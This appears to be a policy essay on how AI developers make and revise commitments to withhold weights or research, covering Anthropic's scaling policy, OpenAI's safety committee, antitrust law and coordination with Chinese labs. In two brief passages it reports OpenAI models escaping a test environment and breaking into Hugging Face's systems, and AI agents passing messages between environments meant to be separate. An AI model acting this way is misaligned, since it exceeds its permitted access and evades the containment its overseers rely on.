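The framework did not include safeguards for models at its highest risk level, "critical". OpenAI planned to write them before it built such a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points out that the company judged its Astra model to have critical hacking ability before it had written these safeguards. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and testing, and announced in August 2026 that it would adopt new safeguards and update the framework. The pause suggests that OpenAI took the limit seriously. But a company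 that writes its rules after building the model already knows what it would have to give up under each possible rule.

### What Anthropic changed in its safety policy

The best-known promise of restraint in AI was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The company said it would hold back if its models reached a certain level of capability before the necessary safeguards were ready. This resembled a promise to stop releasing open weights at a capability threshold, although Anthropic keeps its models closed. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

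Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compare the old and new versions in detail.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready | No general commitment to pause |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Anthropic's own commitment | Still a commitment, whatever competitors do |
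| Security against weight theft by hostile states | Anthropic's own commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Anthropic would explain how it had made the risks acceptable | A recommendation that all developers make a strong argument for safety |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

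Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its tests were far more ambiguous than it expected, so it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers. The policy also raises Alexander's earlier worry about Dr. Amoral, that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

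The original promise was already weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. In October 2024 the company widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund therefore doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. But they note that under the old version Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Now, they say, it starts with weaker safeguards and raises them only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

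Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models had not crossed the higher thresholds. Declaring that a model had crossed one could have forced the company into a very damaging pause with little public benefit. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but his account shows a weakness in any promise that depends on the developer's own tests. A lab can avoid openly breaking its promise by deciding that its model hasn't crossed the threshold.

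Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) commits the company to delaying highly capable models in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its close competitors can make such arguments, it will wait until it matches them. Neither commitment applies when a careless competitor is close behind, the situation Bostrom feared most. These commitments may matter soon. Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and it said in November that, based on what it expected, it had met this threshold.

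### When revising a promise is different from breaking it

Karnofsky thinks people should judge each change to a safety policy on its merits, and he objects to the idea that weakening one is dishonourable in itself. He always saw the 2023 policy as a first version. A rigid promise can force a company to spend its effort on the wrong safeguards, and it makes people afraid to admit mistakes.

The earlier example partly supports him. Suppose the lab reaches its threshold and good evidence shows that staying open would harm society by 2 instead of 50. Closing would still leave the lab 5 worse off than staying open, so keeping the promise would do more harm than good. A promise that nobody could revise would be a bad one, because the people who make it know little about future models.

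Critics replied that Anthropic had presented the policy as something firmer. One commenter on LessWrong's copy of Karnofsky's post recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast as he sailed past the Sirens. The commenter also argued that a company has not committed to a pause if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another said people had relied on the promise when making career decisions. Karnofsky answered that there was probably some truth in this, but he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what.

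New evidence cited for changing a promise can be about the danger or about the difficulty of keeping the promise. Anthropic learned something about the danger when it found that its test results were unclear. In May 2025 it switched on stronger protections against biological misuse because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and nine months later it still could not show that the risk was high. That is a good reason to rewrite thresholds. But competition and the lack of regulation bear on the difficulty of keeping the promise, which was foreseeable from the start. Anthropic knew in 2023 that competitors might not pause, which is why its first policy had an exception for that case, and Karnofsky writes that the lack of regulation was not a recent discovery either.

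The timing of a change also matters. Anthropic can fairly say that it revised its pause commitment before reaching the thresholds that would have made the commitment hardest to keep. An earlier change looks worse because it came in May 2025, the same month that Anthropic activated its stronger protections. The company removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its security had to withstand, saying that the models' risks did not warrant protection against them. That may be correct, but an outsider can't easily distinguish it from a company lowering a standard it was about to miss.

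The February revision at first dismayed Williams and Freund, but they came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They still think the revision makes the release of a dangerous model more likely, because breaking an explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is harsher, and describes the company as basically giving up on hard commitments and relying on arguments it finds reasonable.

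### Precise thresholds and outside auditors

A precise threshold makes a breach easier to notice, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter one. A developer could promise to release a model's weights by a set date, or to withhold them if a fine-tuned version scores above a set level on a particular test. Precise thresholds work well for dates, but Anthropic's experience suggests that they work less well for danger. A developer can also train or prepare a model to score just below the threshold. One compromise is to fix the question in advance, such as whether the model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and let someone outside the company choose the tests and judge the results.

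Anthropic now requires an outside review when a risk report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company can't stop them from publishing criticism as long as they don't reveal its confidential information. Anthropic also pays for a yearly check on whether it has followed its procedures. These reviews make it harder for the company to break a promise unnoticed, but the reviewers can't stop a release, and Anthropic's chief executive and another senior employee normally make the final decision.

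### Boards and foundations with a veto

OpenAI has gone further by giving a committee of its non-profit foundation the power to stop a release. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required its directors to make safety and security decisions by considering only its mission, not investors' profits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified during the Musk trial that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that other releases had been delayed because it wanted more information. He said the company had not resisted.

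This is better evidence than a written policy, because the committee has used its power. But *Not For Private Gain* questions how independent the committee can be. As of September, Kolter was the only director of the foundation who did not also sit on the company's board, and the committee's part-time members had no known staff of their own. The committee can only veto what it knows about, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what it learned before July 2026, when the company disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

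Anthropic's board can change the company's Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and appoints some of its directors. The trust has to approve a risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks from other developers. But the trust cannot veto changes to the policy, so the board could remove that requirement. Meta's plan for its board to approve safety criteria has a similar limit, because Zuckerberg controls the company.

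Such vetoes help only with a promise to restrict openness. OpenAI's committee can block a model's release, but it has no known power to make the company publish weights or research. Its veto therefore wouldn't help if OpenAI closed early for profit and cited safety.

### Contracts and escrow

A contract could bind a developer to open a model. Software companies sometimes leave their source code with an escrow agent, an independent firm that gives it to customers if the supplier goes out of business. A developer could deposit a model's weights with such an agent, which would publish them on an agreed date unless an outside auditor found them dangerous. This could have made xAI's promise to open Grok 3 much more believable. The agent would need very good security, because thieves could target it as well as the developer.

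To make a promise to close believable, a developer could deposit money that it would lose if it released a model above the threshold. In the example, any deposit above 5 would be enough if a breach were certain to be discovered. But a developer would probably agree to this only if it gained something in return, such as a large government contract.

OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general are the closest real case. They require the company to adopt its 2018 charter as the principles for carrying out its mission, so the charter still has some force even though Altman left it out of his 2026 principles. But the agreements do little to settle what OpenAI must share, because the charter only forecast, in vague terms, that the company would publish less.

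### Staff who would object

Employees often know about a broken promise before anyone else. Anthropic lets its staff report breaches anonymously and has promised not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees can read its risk reports in full, though until July all staff with ordinary clearance could. Karnofsky thinks embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews can push a company to meet its goals without any threat of a pause.

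Staff can also harm a company that breaks its promise by leaving, since experienced AI researchers are hard to replace. But many own shares in the company, which gives them a reason to accept a profitable change. They may also fail to recognise a problem. In May 2026, an OpenAI team noticed that AI agents were exchanging messages between environments that should have been separate, but did not understand how serious this was. The Anthropic employees who had described the company's policy as binding could not or did not prevent its revision.

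### Laws that hold a company to its own framework

California's SB 53 penalises companies that depart from their published safety frameworks. This gives their promises legal force, but it may also make them promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the California law and European rules. According to Not For Private Gain, it leaves out the older framework's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capability, and mostly covers models that outsiders can use. The older framework also commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while the new one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". Anthropic also has a separate document for its legal duties. The promises that a court can enforce are therefore narrower than the ones the companies advertise.

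The penalties are also small. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation. If each unit in the example were worth $100 million, the lab would close only if it expected to lose more than $500 million by staying open. A company can also legally change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change.

A stronger law could require a minimum framework, so that companies could not avoid penalties by promising less. It could also reduce what a lab loses by closing. The lab in the example loses 8 partly because its users can move to a competitor that stays open. If the law held competitors to the same limit and this loss fell to 4, any expected penalty above 1 would make the lab keep its promise.

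## Should a lab restrict disclosure alone or together with others?

A lab acting alone can withhold a paper or a model's weights without asking competitors or risking a lawsuit for colluding with them. But it controls only its own disclosures, so it usually gains just the time until someone else rediscovers the method, copies the model's abilities or hires people who know how it works.

### How much time one lab can buy

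In September 2024 OpenAI launched a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI did not publish the training method, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to stop competitors from training on the full text. DeepSeek previewed a similar model 69 days after that launch, and 130 days after it, DeepSeek released the weights of R1 with a paper explaining the method. Mark Chen, who helped lead OpenAI's research, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1.

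| What the developer withheld | Comparable model from another developer | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of GPT-3, May 2020 | Meta's OPT-175B, shared with researchers in May 2022 | 2 years |
| Weights of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 4 months |
| Training method and full reasoning of o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Weights of Claude Mythos Preview, and public access to it, April 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.3, for hacking, by September 2026 | About 5 months |

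The delay was longest for GPT-3, even though OpenAI had published its method. In 2020 few other organisations were willing to spend millions of dollars on training a language model, but by 2024 many were. These cases probably understate how long a secret can last, because outsiders may never hear of secrets that nobody has matched.

Having more competitors shortens the delay even if none of them is fast. Suppose each competitor will rediscover and publish a method at a random time in the next twelve months. The method stays private for an average of six months with one competitor, three months with three, and one month with eleven.

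A lab that sells access to its model also exposes it to distillation, in which others train their own models on its answers. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that finding or creating good training data is a major part of current AI research, which makes a stronger model's answers valuable to competitors. In early 2025 a team of academic researchers trained an open model, s1, on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips, and s1 beat OpenAI's o1-preview on some competition mathematics.

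Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites testimony that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation has helped shrink that lead to 4 to 6 months. A White House official has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Nobody has measured how much of the lost lead is due to distillation and how much to Chinese labs' own research.

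Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, and in 2025 Meta hired several people who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. They could not legally bring code or documents, but they knew which approaches had worked. Bostrom noted that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, so secrecy may encourage such moves.

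### The most optimistic lab decides

If several labs have made the same dangerous discovery, any one of them can publish it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the resulting problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Each lab estimates, with some error, whether publication would do more good than harm. The discovery stays private only if every lab decides against publishing, so the lab with the most favourable estimate decides for all of them. The labs will therefore publish too often, even if they all care only about the public good. Auctions have a similar "winner's curse", in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

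Suppose publication would be harmful, and each lab has a 10% chance of misjudging it as beneficial. With three independent labs, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. With ten, it rises to 65%. But if all ten relied on the same faulty test, the chance would stay close to 10%.

Bostrom and his colleagues suggested several remedies. The labs could discuss their evidence before anyone acts. A lab could also remember that its decision to publish matters only if all the others have held back, which is a reason to doubt its optimism. Or it could defer to the group, for instance by accepting a majority vote. If three labs voted, at least two would have to be mistaken for harmful information to be published, and the probability of that happening would fall from 27% to 2.8%.

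In AI, other labs' silence about a method is an unreliable sign that they consider it dangerous. If nine competitors withhold a method, they may only be protecting a trade secret. Labs can avoid this problem by discussing the method or voting on whether to disclose it, but competitors need to trust one another enough to discuss it at all.

### When too much restraint is the greater worry

Letting any one lab block a release leads to too much caution. Suppose ten labs agree to release a model only if all of them consent, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one. They would block about 65% of safe releases. A majority vote would rarely block a safe model or release a dangerous one, but only if the labs' errors were independent.

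Labs that decide together will tend to make the same mistake if they all profit from it. For example, companies that sell closed models earn more when customers have fewer free alternatives, so if they voted on whether open weights are safe, they would probably be too cautious. Too much restriction is also the greater worry for everyday uses where mistakes do little damage or are easy to correct.

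A lab should also be able to issue warnings alone. If it discovers that a widely used safety method fails, it can protect everyone by publishing the finding. If publishing required the other labs' consent, a lab that relied on the method could keep the failure secret by refusing.

### What labs have done separately

Anthropic restricted its publishing early, explaining in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had also trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, when Claude's lead over other public models had narrowed. Anthropic delayed its own product by about a year, but it could have delayed the public's first experience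 of such a chatbot by at most about half a year.

Anthropic's policy covered research papers but not the abilities of its products. The company later sold some of the world's most capable models. Competitors learned from them what was possible and, if Anthropic's accusations are right, some used the models' outputs as training data.

Google DeepMind restricted its publishing later, apparently for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, which had interviewed seven current and former researchers, reported that the lab now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had made all papers harder to get approved. One researcher could not imagine the lab publishing the transformer paper today. DeepSeek matched o1 in less than six months, so for some methods a six-month delay may provide most of the advantage that secrecy could.

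The newspaper also reported that Google DeepMind had blocked a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals, and another about weaknesses in ChatGPT. Publishing those findings would have helped users and other labs protect themselves, so blocking them is much harder to defend on safety grounds than delaying publication of a training method.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, models, business practices and effects on the public. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that it then fell to 40. That edition, published in December 2025, also raised the standard for several measures and scored some secretive companies for the first time, so disclosure may have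 declined less than the average suggests.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports a fall in participation: 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. Meta's score dropped by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, while IBM scored 95, the highest so far. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both release their models' weights. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it, not on industry-wide incentives.

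A lower score on the Index isn't always bad for safety, because the Index gives credit for training details that could help a competitor as well as for information about a product's effects on the public. Among the six companies scored in all three years, Anthropic rose from fifth to second while keeping its weights and most of its training methods private. A lab can therefore withhold what helps others build powerful models and still tell the public more than its competitors do.

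### What American companies have agreed to do together

The main formal channel between the leading American companies is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds: flaws in models, threats such as attempts to steal them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Under the agreement, a company can warn the others about a new way around safeguards before criminals hear of it.

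The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have used the agreement to share information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) and improved safety procedures. Outsiders can't easily judge how much this has helped. Sharing is voluntary, and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is not a member. The agreement makes companies more open with one another about dangers but does not commit them to withhold anything from the public.

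The companies have found it harder to act against distillation. FDD (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced in April that they would share information about Chinese distillation attempts through the Forum. Two months later, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that members had cautiously discussed how to recognise distillation but, because of antitrust concerns, "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". In his written testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) asked for clear guidance on which security information companies may share.

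In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the work. None of these commitments limits the publication of research or the release of weights.

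The accord could still affect open releases indirectly. Its controls cover deployment, so an auditor might examine how Meta or Nvidia tests a model before releasing its weights. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could later include rules for releases. Reuters reported in December that they had until the end of the month to form the internal teams and hire auditors. But the accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amazon, whose Ergo is the leading American open-weight model, did not sign it.

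### Whether competitors may legally agree to hold back

Antitrust law generally lets a company decide alone to sell less or publish less, but is stricter about similar agreements between competitors. American courts condemn some agreements automatically, including many agreements to limit output. They judge others by a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it. Safety may not count as such a benefit. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an argument by an engineers' association that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings.

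On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together for safety. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that an agreement to slow progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

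The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they object to what the complaint calls substituting "collective restraint for individual accountability". The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior staff at several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs would have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and several executives praising an essay on the same day may not be enough. The suit is about the pace of development, but a joint decision to withhold weights or papers could lead to a similar suit.

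Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety discussions, while Altman thought companies could start work without one. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that if officials could excuse harm to competition for the sake of safety, they would soon excuse it for other political goals. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

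Guidance has a serious weakness because it doesn't stop customers or states from suing. The Just Security article therefore favours a law, though its writers helped develop one. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in the U.S. Senate in July, would let competitors share information about serious AI risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit a model's development or release if they notified the Justice Department first. In court, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce those risks.

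The bill would probably cover an agreement to withhold weights, because it mentions limits on releasing AI. It is less clear whether it would cover an agreement to withhold papers on training methods, which may matter more in a close race. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown. The administration has been hostile to this.

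### Whether coordination can work without Chinese labs

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese developers, who make most of the leading open-weight models. If every American lab withheld its weights, people could still download a strong Chinese model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Coordination among American labs might delay the next Chinese model. If Chinese labs rely heavily on distillation, they can't start copying a new American model until they have access to it. Suppose three American labs finish equally good models at the same time. Two of them offer theirs only to trusted security teams for 90 days, while the third immediately sells its model to everyone. Chinese labs can start copying the third model right away, so the other two lose sales without gaining much time. If all three waited, the copying would start 90 days later. But waiting would delay Chinese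 models much less if Chinese labs depend mainly on their own research.

Some Chinese companies are becoming more cautious about releases. DeepSeek's December policy is one example, and Alibaba and Tencent plan to weaken their models' hacking abilities. Commercial interest may also play a part, as it seems to at Meta. Alibaba had already kept its largest Qwen model, Qwen3-Max, closed in September 2025.

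In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, promoted open-source AI in its "AI Plus" plan, but a month later an official safety framework warned that open models could make it easier for criminals to train harmful ones. The government does not appear to have banned companies from releasing the weights of advanced models.

Chinese labs also face the unilateralist's curse, since a single risky release by Moonshot or Zhipu could lead DeepSeek to loosen its restrictions too. A Chinese agreement or regulation could therefore be useful even without an American one. Agreement between the two countries may be harder while American companies are cooperating partly to stop Chinese labs from copying them. The Schiff-Banks bill, for example, includes Chinese distillation that seriously threatens national security among the risks that justify coordination.

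### Safety agreements that also protect profits

An agreement among labs can stop the most optimistic one from deciding for everyone, and it keeps careful labs from losing customers to a less careful competitor. But it can also shield its members from competition. Open models are usually much cheaper than closed ones, so if the large American developers agreed to release no more weights, customers wanting an American model would have to pay more or use an older one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts that AI companies are sincere in asking for both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another way to organise safety talks.

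Joint restrictions could also concentrate power. If a few companies decide together which organisations may use their strongest models, those left out have no other supplier, whereas a competitor may still serve an organisation that only one company has excluded. Zuckerberg described this danger, though Meta would itself belong to almost any such group.

The Schiff-Banks bill contains some protection against abuse, since the Justice Department could ask a court to stop an agreement that would probably increase the covered risks overall. But the companies' notices would stay secret, so customers might not know that an agreement existed. The bill explicitly rules out using the exemption for price-fixing and boycotts when companies share information, but it does not repeat that rule for agreements to delay releases. For those agreements, courts would have to rely on the requirement that safety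 be almost the only purpose, which is hard to judge when the delay is also profitable.

Sharing information about flaws and attacks carries much less risk of collusion than a joint delay, because each company still decides what to release. A joint delay is easier to justify if the companies base it on a specific dangerous ability, let someone outside the industry examine the evidence, and set an end date. That date should depend on how far ahead of everyone else the group is. Once an outside lab has released an equivalent model, continuing the delay does little to keep the ability from attackers but still limits competition.
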